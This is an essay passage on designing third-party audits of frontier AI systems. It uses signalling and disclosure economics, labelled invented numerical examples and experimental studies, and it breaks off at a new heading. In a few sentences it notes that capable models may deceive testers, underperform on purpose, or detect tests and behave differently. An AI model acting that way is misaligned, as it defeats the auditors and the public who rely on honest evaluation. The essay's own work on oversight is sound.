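# Designing third-party audits that tell safe frontier AI systems from unsafe ones

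## What an audit must find out, and what the developer already knows

In a third-party audit of an AI system, an outside organisation examines whether the system is safe and whether the developer's statements about it are true. Financial auditors do something similar for company accounts, and testing laboratories do it for consumer products. For the most capable AI systems, the practice is new and mostly voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document in which they agreed, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

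A developer knows more about its system than the auditor does, and a developer with an unsafe system would like it to pass for a safe one. Whether an audit can overcome this depends on both the quality of the tests and the audit regime, meaning the rules on who tests, who chooses the tests, who pays, who sees the results and what follows from them. The auditor can learn from developers' behavior if the regime leads those with safe systems to act differently from those with unsafe ones, but otherwise has only the test results to go on.

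### Evaluation, verification and audit

People in the field use these words loosely, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives each a separate meaning. The paper, which has 48 authors, proposes how private auditors could examine AI companies.

They define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art across a broad set of capability benchmarks. As the state of the art advances, older systems stop qualifying. They based the definition on capability rather than computing power or research spending because capability bears more directly on risk. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models from scratch or significantly extends what existing ones can do.

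An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Researchers usually give the system questions or scenarios and study its responses. Some evaluations measure what the system can do, for instance in hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour. Verification is narrower and means checking whether one specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, so that others can rely on what the organisation has stated or on its compliance with a standard.

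In a *frontier AI audit*, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information both verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The access is the most demanding condition, and Brundage and colleagues say that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. There was a looser field of third-party assessment, but most of it was done by evaluators with the same access as any member of the public.

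Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objects in a post on the forum LessWrong that papers on auditing, including this one, conflate two different jobs. One is generating facts, as when an evaluator tests an AI model for dangerous capabilities. The other is analysing evidence, as when a reviewer judges whether the conclusions in a company's risk report follow. He thinks the skills differ enough that the same organisation need not do both, and he suspects that when the risks become serious, companies will still supply most of the relevant facts themselves. The objection seems right. Simple models of auditing in which the auditor runs a test with known pass rates cover only fact generation, and leave out the reviewer, who has to judge facts that mostly came from the company under review.

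### Why outsiders know less

Developers usually don't disclose their training data, model architectures, training procedures or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). An outsider without access to these must infer from a model's behaviour on a finite set of test cases whether it complies with a rule. The outsider therefore faces statistical uncertainty as well as missing information, as *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out. Where the law also makes the regulator prove non-compliance, the regulator's ignorance helps the developer.

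The gap is wider still for systems that a company uses only in-house. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. The problem is partly circular, because a regulator needs facts about training compute, capabilities and use to show that a system falls under its authority, but often has no power to demand those facts until it has shown this.

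Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time, for several reasons. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems internal, or offer versions with fewer guardrails only to selected customers, so testing the public product would reveal little. They may withhold details of risks and safeguards because criminals could use them. When a system combines several interacting models, it is harder to infer from its outputs how it produced them. And more capable models may deceive their testers or underperform on purpose.

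Outside auditors also get little time with a system, while its developer has had it since before it finished training. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release, but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. An official at Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

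Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for private oversight bodies partly because a specialised body with its own technical staff would have a smaller information gap with developers than a government agency, though Ball expects some gap to persist.

Developers do not fully understand their own systems either. Brundage and colleagues give this as one of two reasons why internal evaluation falls short. The other is that a company racing to release a product has an interest in finding it safe. So the developer's private knowledge is better described as a well-informed opinion. Even if an audit regime got every developer to reveal exactly what it knew, the results would still include the developers' mistakes.

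### Types, separation and pooling

Economists sum up a player's private information in a variable called its *type* (Sobel, 2007, *Signaling Games*). The simplest model of an audit has two types, safe and unsafe. The developer knows the type, but the auditor starts with only a *prior*, the probability it gives to each type before seeing any evidence.

The usual illustration is a used car. In *Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994), the car is either a "lemon" (bad) or a "peach" (good), the seller knows which, and the seller can offer a warranty of zero to four months. A long warranty costs the owner of a lemon more, because lemons break down. If all peach owners offer four months and all lemon owners offer nothing, the buyer can infer the car's quality from the warranty. This is *separation*. If every owner offers the same warranty, the buyer learns nothing from it and keeps their prior belief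 about the car. This is *pooling*. *Partial separation* lies between the two. For example, all peach owners and a third of lemon owners might offer four months, while the other lemon owners offer nothing. A buyer who sees no warranty then knows that the car is a lemon, while a buyer who sees four months can be more confident than before, though not certain, that it is a peach.

These all describe an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which neither side would gain by changing its own conduct alone. The same game can have many equilibria. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) shows this with the best-known example, in which able workers acquire education to prove their ability to employers. That game has a continuum of separating equilibria, a continuum of pooling equilibria and some partly separating ones.

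Beliefs can sustain a pooling equilibrium, in which all types send the same signal, even when the rules make separation possible. In Sobel's construction, the receiver takes any other signal as a sign of the worst type, so nobody deviates and the belief is never contradicted. The same could happen in auditing. If auditors took an unusually long safety report as a sign that something was wrong, safe developers would stick to the customary length.

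### Who moves first

There are two broad ways to arrange the encounter between developer and auditor.

In *developer-led disclosure*, which economists call signalling, the developer knows its type and moves first. It decides what evidence to publish, or takes some burdensome step, such as opening its records to outsiders, in the hope of convincing the auditor. The auditor observes this, revises its beliefs, and then clears or refuses the system according to what seems best at that point. Clearance is permission, or a favourable verdict, that lets the developer release the system in full.

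With a *menu of tests*, which economists call screening, the auditor moves first by announcing several test packages and the consequences attached to each. For example, one package might be a short test that can lead only to a limited release, and another a long test that can lead to full clearance. The developer then picks a package, the test takes place, and the announced consequence follows. The auditor can learn from the developer's choice as well as from the test result.

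Kreps and Sobel distinguish signalling from screening by which party leads in setting the terms. Rasmusen (2005), in *Moral Hazard*, distinguishes them by timing. A worker who acquires a credential before any employer has made an offer is signalling, while one who acquires it in response to a wage offer is being screened. He adds that many economists fail to notice the difference and use the two words interchangeably.

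It is an easy mistake to make, because the same choice can turn up under both headings. Sobel describes a driver who accepts partial insurance and thereby signals low risk. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, describes insurers who sort their customers by offering cheaper cover to those willing to accept a higher deductible. The driver ends up with much the same policy either way. What differs is whether the uninformed side fixed its response in advance. The insurer in Arrow's account has already set the price of each option before the customer chooses. An auditor who offers a menu likewise has to bind itself to the consequences it has announced, even if the developer's choice later makes it wish that it had announced something else. Economists call this ability *commitment*, and developer-led disclosure does not require it. (Brundage and colleagues also use the word "menu", for a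 scale of four assurance levels that differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. That is a menu of kinds of audit, and its purpose is not to make developers reveal their type.)

### Hidden facts and hidden actions

So far the developer's secret has been whether the system is safe. A developer can also conceal what it did, such as cutting short its own safety testing or ignoring a warning from its security team. Arrow calls the first kind of secret hidden information and the second hidden action; the older names are adverse selection and moral hazard. His examples of hidden action include a physician whose diligence the patient cannot judge, a driver whose care nobody observes until there is a collision, and a polluter whom society cannot fully monitor. For hidden information, he works through the case of a monopoly utility that cannot tell which customers have high demand. He also mentions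 insurance, where some customers know better than the company how likely they are to make a claim.

The two problems call for different remedies. If the secret is a fact about the system, the system is already safe or unsafe when the auditor arrives, and the auditor's job is to sort developers correctly. If the secret is an action by the developer, sorting comes too late, so the auditor has to deter carelessness beforehand. One test can serve both purposes, because it sorts existing systems and gives developers who expect it a reason to do better work. Brundage and colleagues list this incentive among the likely benefits of auditing, since developers who expect an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier.

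Whether a system is dangerous is a separate question from whether its developer is careless, though the two often go together. A careful company can build a system that is dangerous because it is very capable, discover this, and hold it back. Testing the model would catch that danger, but it would miss a company's carelessness if the model it released was too weak to do much damage.

The carelessness still matters, because a favourable result from a careless company may not stay true for long. Brundage and colleagues note that companies often update a system without giving third parties access to reassess it. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. They call it an abstraction error when an auditor tests one component and draws a conclusion about the company. They report that assessments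 at the end of 2025 focused heavily on models and looked less often at safety culture or governance.

The two-type model covers only one hidden fact, whether a single system is safe. It assumes that this is settled before the audit begins and that the developer knows the answer. It leaves out how much effort the developer puts into safety and the possibility that the developer is honestly mistaken about the system. One could relabel the types as "careful company" and "careless company" and treat the tests as inspections of company practice, and much of the reasoning would still apply. Tracking the system and the company together would take at least four types, since either kind of company can have a safe or an unsafe system.

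### A numerical example

An example with invented numbers makes it possible to compare regimes. Nobody has measured these quantities for real AI systems.

| | Safe system | Unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of developers | 70% | 30% |
| Value to the public if the auditor clears it | +100 | −300 |
| Value to the public if the auditor refuses it | 0 | 0 |
| Value of clearance to the developer | 100 | 100 |
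| Value of refusal to the developer | 0 | 0 |
| Developer's cost for each week of deep testing | 5 | 20 |
| Auditor's cost for each week of deep testing | 8 | 8 |

The auditor in this example wants what is best for the public. The example depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that an unsafe developer wants clearance exactly as much as a safe one does. Both can announce for free that their systems are safe, so the auditor learns nothing if both do. The second is that a week of deep testing costs an unsafe developer four times as much as a safe one. This is plausible, since testers are more likely to find faults in an unsafe system that the developer must then repair or explain, but a real developer might not fit the assumption.

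Suppose first that the auditor knows only the shares. If it clears everyone, the average value to the public for each developer is

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−300) = 70 − 90 = −20.

An uninformed auditor refuses everyone, because that gives 0, which is better than clearing everyone. This protects the public from the unsafe systems but also deprives it of the safe ones. An auditor who could see each developer's type would clear only the safe systems and gain 70 on average, so 70 is the most any audit regime could add in this example, before its own costs.

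If a system has probability *p* of being unsafe, the expected value of clearing it is 100(1 − *p*) − 300*p*, or 100 − 400*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 25%. The prior of 30% is only slightly above that threshold, so even modest evidence of safety can change the decision.

Now let the auditor require one test of every developer. All of them take it, so their conduct reveals nothing, and whatever the auditor learns comes from the results. Suppose safe systems pass 95% of the time and unsafe systems 20% of the time. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a system which passed is nevertheless unsafe. It divides the share of all systems that are unsafe and pass by the share of all systems that pass:

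(0.3 × 0.20) ÷ (0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.06 ÷ 0.725 = 8.3%.

That is well under 25%, so the auditor clears the systems that pass. It refuses those that fail, because 87% of them are unsafe.

With a weaker test, which unsafe systems pass 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.18 ÷ 0.845, or 21.3%. A pass still justifies clearance, but only just. The counts for 1,000 developers show how much worse the outcome is:

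| Per 1,000 developers | Unsafe systems pass 20% of the time | Unsafe systems pass 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 665 | 665 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 60 | 180 |
| Unsafe share of those that pass | 8.3% | 21.3% |
| Safe systems that fail | 35 | 35 |
| Average value to the public per developer, before testing costs | 48.5 | 12.5 |

The weaker test lets through three times as many unsafe systems and loses about three quarters of the benefit. If the test takes a week, the auditor's cost of 8 reduces the averages to 40.5 and 4.5. If the weaker test took two weeks, its cost of 16 would exceed its benefit, and the auditor would do better to skip the test and refuse everyone. Once unsafe systems pass more than about 74% of the time, the test is useless even if it cost nothing, because the chance that a system is unsafe stays above 25% even after a pass. Unsafe systems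 might pass that often because the test checks for the wrong things, or because the model detects the test and behaves differently during it.

What developers choose to do can be as informative as a test. If all 700 safe developers take some voluntary step and 100 of the 300 unsafe ones copy them, the 200 who don't are all unsafe. Of the 800 who do, 12.5% are unsafe. By clearing those 800, the auditor gains an average of 40 per developer without any testing, close to what the good one-week test achieved. It is hard to find a step that most unsafe developers wouldn't copy.

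## Letting developers choose what evidence to publish

AI developers already publish a good deal about the safety of their models, and they choose what to include. A new model usually comes with a *system card*, a document in which the developer describes the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards. Developers can leave out bad results. Even so, according to a well-known argument in economics, outsiders can sometimes learn everything, because developers with good results will publish them and readers can draw their own conclusions about those that don't.

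### Why silence can be bad news

The argument, which economists call *unraveling*, goes back to Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

Suppose four developers have systems worth 100, 30, 10 and 0 to a customer. Each developer knows its own system's value and has test results that prove it. It can publish or withhold the results, but it can't forge them. The customer knows the four values but not which developer has which, and pays whatever a system seems to be worth on average.

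If all four stay silent, the customer pays 35 for any of the systems. The best developer can get 100 by publishing, so it does. The customer now knows that a silent system is worth 30 at most, and the average for the remaining three falls to 13.3. That makes publishing worthwhile for the developer at 30, and so on down:

| Systems whose developers are silent | Average value of a silent system | Developer that gains by publishing |
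|---|---|---|
| 100, 30, 10, 0 | 35 | 100 |
| 30, 10, 0 | 13.3 | 30 |
| 10, 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | none |

In the end, only the worst developer withholds its evidence, which reveals that it is the worst. This complete separation requires no regulator and no commitment from the customer, as long as the customer assumes the worst of any developer that withholds evidence.

The rounds in the table are steps in working out the answer. In the standard model all the developers decide at once, so the developer at 10 has to predict that the one at 30 will publish, which depends on what the one at 100 does.

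### Where the argument breaks down

The customer has to be able to check the evidence. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on a model that anyone can use, but they can't rerun a test that the developer ran on an internal version without safeguards. They have to trust the developer's report of that result, and an unsafe developer can make the same claim as easily as a safe one.

The customer also has to know that the evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that developers with bad results can otherwise hide among those that have no results. Suppose that half the developers at each quality level never ran the tests. Tested developers with results of 100 or 30 still publish, while those with 10 or 0 stay silent. Two thirds of the silent developers are then untested, with systems worth 35 on average, and one third are tested, with systems worth 5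 on average. The customer pays 25 for a silent developer's system, so the tested developers at 10 and 0 are paid more than their systems are worth. This situation seems common in AI, because outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has tested for a particular danger.

Publishing may also be costly. Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, considered firms whose rivals could use what they disclosed. If publishing costs 20 in the example, the best developer still publishes, since 80 is better than 35. But the developer at 30 would be left with 10, and it gets 13.3 by staying silent. Unraveling stops after one round, and customers can't tell a fairly good system from a worthless one. AI developers have rivals too. (The cost here is the same for everyone. A step that costs an unsafe developer more than a safe one can work as a costly signal, which is a different mechanism.)

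Finally, customers may not be sceptical enough. If they kept paying 35 for a system with no published evidence, regardless of what other developers published, only the best developer would publish. A worthless system would then sell for 35, more than the developer of a system worth 30 could get by publishing.

### Publishing the best of ten tests

In the example so far, each developer has a single body of evidence that it can publish or withhold. Real developers run many tests and can publish only some of the results, which makes it much easier to mislead.

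In the earlier numerical example, 30% of systems are unsafe, and the better of the two tests passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. A system that passes this test once has an 8.3% chance of being unsafe, well under the 25% limit for clearance.

Now let each developer run ten such tests, with independent errors, and publish only the best result. An unsafe system passes at least one of the ten with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A safe system practically always does. So nearly every developer has a pass to publish, and the chance that a system with a published pass is unsafe is

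(0.3 × 0.893) ÷ (0.3 × 0.893 + 0.7) = 27.7%.

That chance is barely below the auditor's initial 30% and is too high for clearance. An auditor who believes that the published test was the only one will estimate the chance at 8.3% and clear the system. The auditor expects the public to gain 48.5 per developer, but the public loses about 10. A single published pass would not justify clearance even with seven tests instead of ten.

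If the developers published all ten results, the auditor could tell safe systems from unsafe ones almost perfectly. About 99.9% of safe systems would pass at least seven of the ten tests, compared with fewer than 0.1% of unsafe ones. Errors in real tests of a single model are probably correlated, so an unsafe developer would have fewer chances of a lucky pass, but a reader would also learn less from the full set of results than these figures imply.

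Developers can benefit from publishing selectively because the auditor doesn't know how many tests they ran. If it did, developers with nine or ten passes would publish them all, and publishing only one would suggest that the developer had failed most of the others. This is the problem Dye described, repeated for every test. Readers can sometimes notice a missing result, for instance when a developer reports a benchmark for one model but not the next, but they can't if the test never appeared in public.

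### Experiments with people who can stay silent

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument with a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and could disclose it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was unfavourable. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they didn't see, at least without repeated feedback.

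The senders seem to have known that receivers would be lenient. When Jin and colleagues asked them how they expected receivers to act, their answers were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. The withholding therefore looks more like a sensible response to lenient receivers than a mistake. A column on the findings at VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. Auditors who interpret omissions leniently should expect developers to leave out more.

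Readers' leniency is only part of the problem, though. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) set up a labour market in which workers could reveal their productivity at a cost, and found that unraveling happened often but less often than theory predicted. According to Benndorf's *Privacy and Economics*, 204 people in Berlin played in fixed groups of six for 15 rounds. In each round, the six received different productivities and decided simultaneously whether to reveal them. Those who revealed earned their productivity minus a cost of 100, while those who concealed each earned the average productivity of the concealers in their group. A formula set this pay, so there were no human employers who could be too lenient towards workers who concealed.

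The experimenters rotated three sets of worker productivities. In equilibrium, only the best worker should reveal their productivity with one set, the best three with another, and everyone but the worst with the third. Across all three sets, half the workers should reveal. Only 41% did when the instructions used neutral wording, and 36% did when the instructions described productivity as the worker's health and disclosure as buying a health certificate.

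Most of the shortfall came from the set in which five of the six should reveal:

| Worker's productivity | Choice in equilibrium | Steps of reasoning needed | Share revealing, neutral wording | Share revealing, health wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 607 | reveal | 1 | 96% | 85% |
| 582 | reveal | 2 | 91% | 81% |
| 551 | reveal | 3 | 78% | 65% |
| 510 | reveal | 4 | 71% | 44% |
| 448 | reveal | 5 | 35% | 32% |
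| 200 | conceal | 1 | 0% | 10% |

The worker at 607 has an easy decision. The worker at 448 gains from revealing only if all four workers above reveal first, and has to work out that they will. Benndorf therefore attributes much of the pattern to limited depth of reasoning. Workers also erred mostly by concealing. With neutral wording, they concealed 21% of the time when they should have revealed, and revealed less than 4% of the time when they should have concealed.

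If developers behave in the same way, the ones that wrongly stay silent will be those with mediocre results, not those with the best. Their silence makes the worst developers harder to identify, because a silent developer might only have mediocre results.

Unraveling may go further outside the laboratory. Benndorf points out that people in real markets can often watch what others disclose and respond to it, which takes less foresight than choosing simultaneously. AI developers can do this too, since they release models one after another and can read each other's system cards. He also notes that keeping players in the same groups may have encouraged them to cooperate by concealing, which saved everyone the cost of disclosing. This is a weaker reason to expect more unraveling in AI, where a few large developers also face each other repeatedly.

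Practice also helped, and more than 90% of choices matched the equilibrium toward the end of the neutral sessions. In an experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), sellers could reveal the quality of a good before an auction at no cost, and they learned over several rounds to disclose fully. Benndorf later added human employers to the labour market and made disclosure almost free. Unraveling increased dramatically, as theory predicted, but low-productivity workers still concealed too often. Low disclosure costs and experience therefore bring behaviour much closer to the theory, and those who still conceal are mostly near the bottom of the quality range.

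### What readers do with incomplete information

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, studied how people choose among AI systems whose quality is hidden. They simulated the sellers and decided what each label would show, so the experiment tests how people use incomplete information but not what sellers would choose to reveal.

The 330 online participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, and they earned 30 coins if the answer was right. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called "lemons", 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and participants weren't told how many.

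Erlei and colleagues compared three disclosure rules. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons, so only a low score was conclusive. In the last group, nine in ten systems were lemons, and participants also saw a data-quality rating that identified every lemon.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system with a high score is a lemon | Extra coins per ten decisions from showing scores | Extra coins from showing everything |
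|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 36 | not tested |
| 6 | 1 in 3 | 24 | not tested |
| 9 | 3 in 4 | 8 (not statistically significant) | 91 |

Scores didn't make people delegate more often, but they helped them pick better systems. Erlei and colleagues judge that this offset a doubling of the lemons from three to six. With nine lemons, the scores were of little use because most of the high-scoring systems were lemons. Even with full information, participants delegated only 58% of their decisions, although they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time.

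Without any scores, participants learned very little, even though they found out after each decision whether it was right. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. This makes it seem less likely that readers will become sceptical through experience, especially since readers of system cards get much less feedback than these participants did. But the participants were lay people playing for about ten US cents a decision, and professional auditors should do better.

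The scores helped partly because sellers of the weakest lemons could not hide a low one. If disclosure had been voluntary, those sellers would have shown no score, and buyers would have had to infer quality from its absence. Evidence on food labels suggests that shoppers don't make this kind of inference very well. In the studies that Erlei and colleagues review, makers of healthier products often labelled them voluntarily, makers of unhealthy ones often did not, and demand shifted when labels became compulsory. If shoppers had already treated a missing label as bad news, compulsory labels should have changed demand little.

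### What evaluation reports leave out

In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues examined 20 frontier AI evaluation reports released between October 2023 and February 2025. Some came from developers and others from outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). The researchers gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine items, according to how fully it covered them. The scores reflected only how much a report stated, so one that said it had had no outside review, and justified this, could get full marks on the outside review item.

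| What the report should explain | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the evaluation | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for the choice of methods | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions behind the tests | 0.56 |
| Evaluators' access and resources | 0.35 |
| How the developer chose and paid the evaluators, and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

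The reports were fairly informative about the tests but much less so about the conditions under which evaluators ran them. Only 7 of the 20 specified the evaluators' resources, such as model access, computing power or time. Only 3 covered the selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those mostly concerned the people hired to provide a human baseline. None stated when its findings would stop applying, for example after a certain amount of further training.

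Because of these gaps, someone reading a favourable result usually can't tell whether the evaluator had three days with the public version of a model or a month with full access. Finding nothing dangerous shows much less in the first case. The unraveling argument predicts that evaluators with a month and full access would say so, which would make readers suspicious of reports that left this information out. But most reports leave it out, so the omission doesn't make any one of them look suspicious.

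Developers can omit evidence without meaning to conceal it. When Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, one explanation was that authors lacked time or believed the technical details were enough to show the quality of the work. Reporting was also inconsistent within companies. Four documents from Google DeepMind averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44 across the nine items, which looks more like a lack of standards than a strategy. There was also little demand for fuller reporting. Only 2 of 21 governance frameworks, which included laws, voluntary norms and company policies, required or recommended that reports disclose evaluators' access and resources.

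The scoring was coarse and predates the most recent system cards. Like any study of published reports, *Audit Cards* also couldn't count the tests that developers ran and never mentioned. It gives good evidence that readers lack the context to interpret published results, but it can't establish how often developers published only the best of many results.

Staufer and colleagues propose that every report include an "audit card", a standard checklist that covers these items. Under the unraveling argument, this might help even if nobody enforces it, because readers will notice an empty box but may not notice that a free-form report lacks a paragraph on conflicts of interest. Completing the card would take time that evaluators are often short of already, and somebody would still need to catch false entries.

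### The case for voluntary disclosure

Despite these faults, disclosure is cheap and quick. A developer can publish its results the day it releases a model, without negotiating access for an outside team or waiting for that team to finish. The auditor doesn't need legal powers. The alternative is rarely a perfect audit, and the experiment with AI lemons suggests that even a crude score can help a good deal when most systems are sound.

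Published evidence is also open to criticism from anyone. A reader may notice a weak method, try to reproduce a result, or ask why a test is missing, whereas only the few people who see a confidential audit can check it. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that evaluators currently use these reports more than policymakers do. This is a limitation if the reports are meant to inform policy, but it also means that their closest readers are those best able to find faults.

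Selective reporting is the gravest problem, and it is harder for outsiders to fix. A developer could announce its tests before running them and promise to publish every result, much as Erlei and colleagues registered the plan for their experiment in advance. This would stop a developer from running ten tests and then choosing which one to publish, unless it had already tried them all in private and announced only those it expected to pass. Someone would have to inspect its internal records to rule that out. Laws could instead require developers to publish every result they have, but a developer that expected a bad result might then choose not to run the test.

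## Costly steps by which a safe developer can prove itself

A safe developer that can't prove itself by publishing evidence might send a *costly signal*, a step that an unsafe developer would lose too much by copying. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) introduced the classic model, which explains why employers might pay more for educated workers even if their education taught them nothing useful.

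### How education can prove ability

In Spence's model, an employer can't observe an applicant's productivity before hiring but can observe their education. In his main example, workers have a productivity of either 1 or 2, and education doesn't change it. Reaching education level *L* costs a less productive worker *L* and a more productive one *L*/2, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches the level it requires and 1 to everyone else.

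If the required level of education is *L*, a less productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − *L* with it, so they have no reason to imitate the more productive workers when *L* is above 1. A more productive worker gets 2 − *L*/2 with education, which is better than 1 when *L* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, and the employer finds that the people it hires are as productive as it believed. Raising the requirement within this range only hurts the productive workers, who need more education to earn the same wage.

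The result depends on an assumption Spence called critical, that the signal costs less for people with the quality the employer wants. If education cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice. He added that a signal can be informative for some jobs and useless for others, because it may cost less for people with one kind of ability but not another. In AI, for instance, a step might cost less for rich developers, whether or not they are safe.

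The job market in Spence's model also differs from frontier AI in two ways that affect how the model applies. An employer soon learns how productive its workers are and can correct a mistaken belief, but an auditor may not find out for years that a system it cleared was unsafe. Job applicants are numerous and seldom look for work, so they have little reason to build a reputation for honesty. AI developers are few and return with every new system, so auditors may learn from their reputations some of what Spence's employers learn from costly signals.

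### Five weeks of testing

In the earlier numerical example, 70% of systems are safe, clearance is worth 100 to any developer, and a week of deep testing costs a safe developer 5 and an unsafe one 20. Suppose developers can volunteer for any number of weeks, and the auditor ignores the results and clears everyone who completes a minimum number of weeks.

| Weeks needed for clearance | What a safe developer gets by volunteering | What an unsafe developer gets by imitating |
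|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85 | 40 |
| 5 | 75 | 0 |
| 12 | 40 | −140 |
| 20 | 0 | −300 |
| 24 | −20 | −380 |

Three weeks is too short, because unsafe developers would volunteer as well. At five weeks or more, they gain nothing by imitating safe developers. (At exactly five weeks, an unsafe developer is indifferent and is assumed not to imitate.) Safe developers would accept up to 20 weeks, so any length from five to 20 weeks can separate the two types. The shortest separating signal is five weeks, which leaves a safe developer with 75.

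With five weeks of testing, the auditor clears every safe system and no unsafe one. This is worth 70 to the public per developer, or 42 after the auditor's testing costs, slightly more than the 40.5 from giving everyone the good one-week test. Longer testing adds costs without improving the auditor's decisions. Beyond 12.5 weeks, the auditor spends more on testing a safe system than the public gains from its release.

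Unsafe developers may value clearance differently from safe ones. If clearance were worth 300 to them, the auditor would have to see 15 weeks before it could rule out imitation, and safe developers would keep only 25. If it were worth more than 400, no length would work, because safe developers would give up first. Whether the signal works therefore depends on its cost to each type relative to what that type gains from being believed.

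### Which equilibrium to expect

Each length from five to 20 weeks has its own equilibrium, in which the auditor believes that anyone who volunteers for less is unsafe. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody volunteers, because the auditor would regard any volunteer as unsafe. Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, proposed narrowing the set of equilibria by ruling out unreasonable beliefs about unexpected moves.

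Their best-known rule is the *intuitive criterion*, which *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) sets out in two steps. If the auditor expects 12 weeks and a developer volunteers for only six, the first step is to find which types could gain from this if the auditor responded as favourably as possible. An unsafe developer couldn't, since it would lose 20 even with clearance, but a safe one could get 70 instead of 40. The second step is to check whether a safe developer would still gain once the auditor had ruled out the unsafe type. It would, because the auditor would now clear it, so the 12-week equilibrium fails the criterion.

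The same argument rules out every period longer than five weeks, as well as the equilibrium in which nobody volunteers. It doesn't rule out five weeks, because an unsafe developer could gain from any shorter period if the auditor accepted it.

With more than two types, theorists often need a stricter rule called D1. Two types might both gain from an unexpected move, but one might gain under a wider range of the auditor's beliefs. Under D1, the auditor should not attribute the move to the other type. In a broad class of games that includes Spence's, D1 selects the separating equilibrium with the least signaling. Eso and Schummer, in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, reach the same outcome by looking for moves that only one particular set of types could have made.

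Joseph Stiglitz objected that this kind of reasoning is inconsistent. Zeng explains the objection with a version of Spence's market in which only 1% of workers are less productive. If nobody acquires education, everyone earns 1.99. The intuitive criterion rejects this outcome because a productive worker would gain by acquiring a tiny amount of education, say 0.015, to earn 2, while a less productive worker would not.

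But if employers rewarded this step, only the less productive workers would go without education, and employers would stop paying them 1.99. Those workers would then want to copy the step, so the requirement would have to rise to 1. Productive workers would end up with 1.5 instead of 1.99 in order to distinguish themselves from 1% of the workforce. Zeng proposes comparing whole equilibria instead. In games like Spence's, this approach selects the equilibrium that is best for the highest type, which here is the one without education.

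### When release is the default

Now suppose that 80% of systems are safe. Clearing everyone gives the public an average of

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−300) = 80 − 60 = 20

per developer, so an auditor who knows only the shares clears everyone. Every developer gets 100 without any testing, and none of them has a reason to signal.

This pooling equilibrium survives both the intuitive criterion and D1. These tests reject an equilibrium only if some type could gain from an unexpected move, and no type could here. A developer that already has clearance can't get more of it, whereas a productive worker earning 1.99 in Spence's market can still hope for 2. The five-week equilibrium also survives if the auditor assumes that anyone who doesn't volunteer is unsafe. But both safe and unsafe developers prefer being cleared without volunteering, so Zeng's approach would select the pooling equilibrium.

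If all the safe developers volunteered for five weeks and only they got clearance, the public would gain 80, or 48 after the auditor's costs, compared with 20 from clearing everyone. But once nobody has volunteered, an auditor who wants what is best for the public has no reason to refuse developers clearance if at least 75% of them are safe. A modest rise in confidence in the industry can therefore remove the signal the auditor would have used to identify the safe systems.

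A developer's motive to prove itself safe depends on what happens if it does nothing. Where developers can release systems without anyone's permission, they are in effect already cleared, even if most systems are unsafe. A voluntary audit must then offer some other reward, such as customers who would otherwise stay away.

### Choosing a tough test

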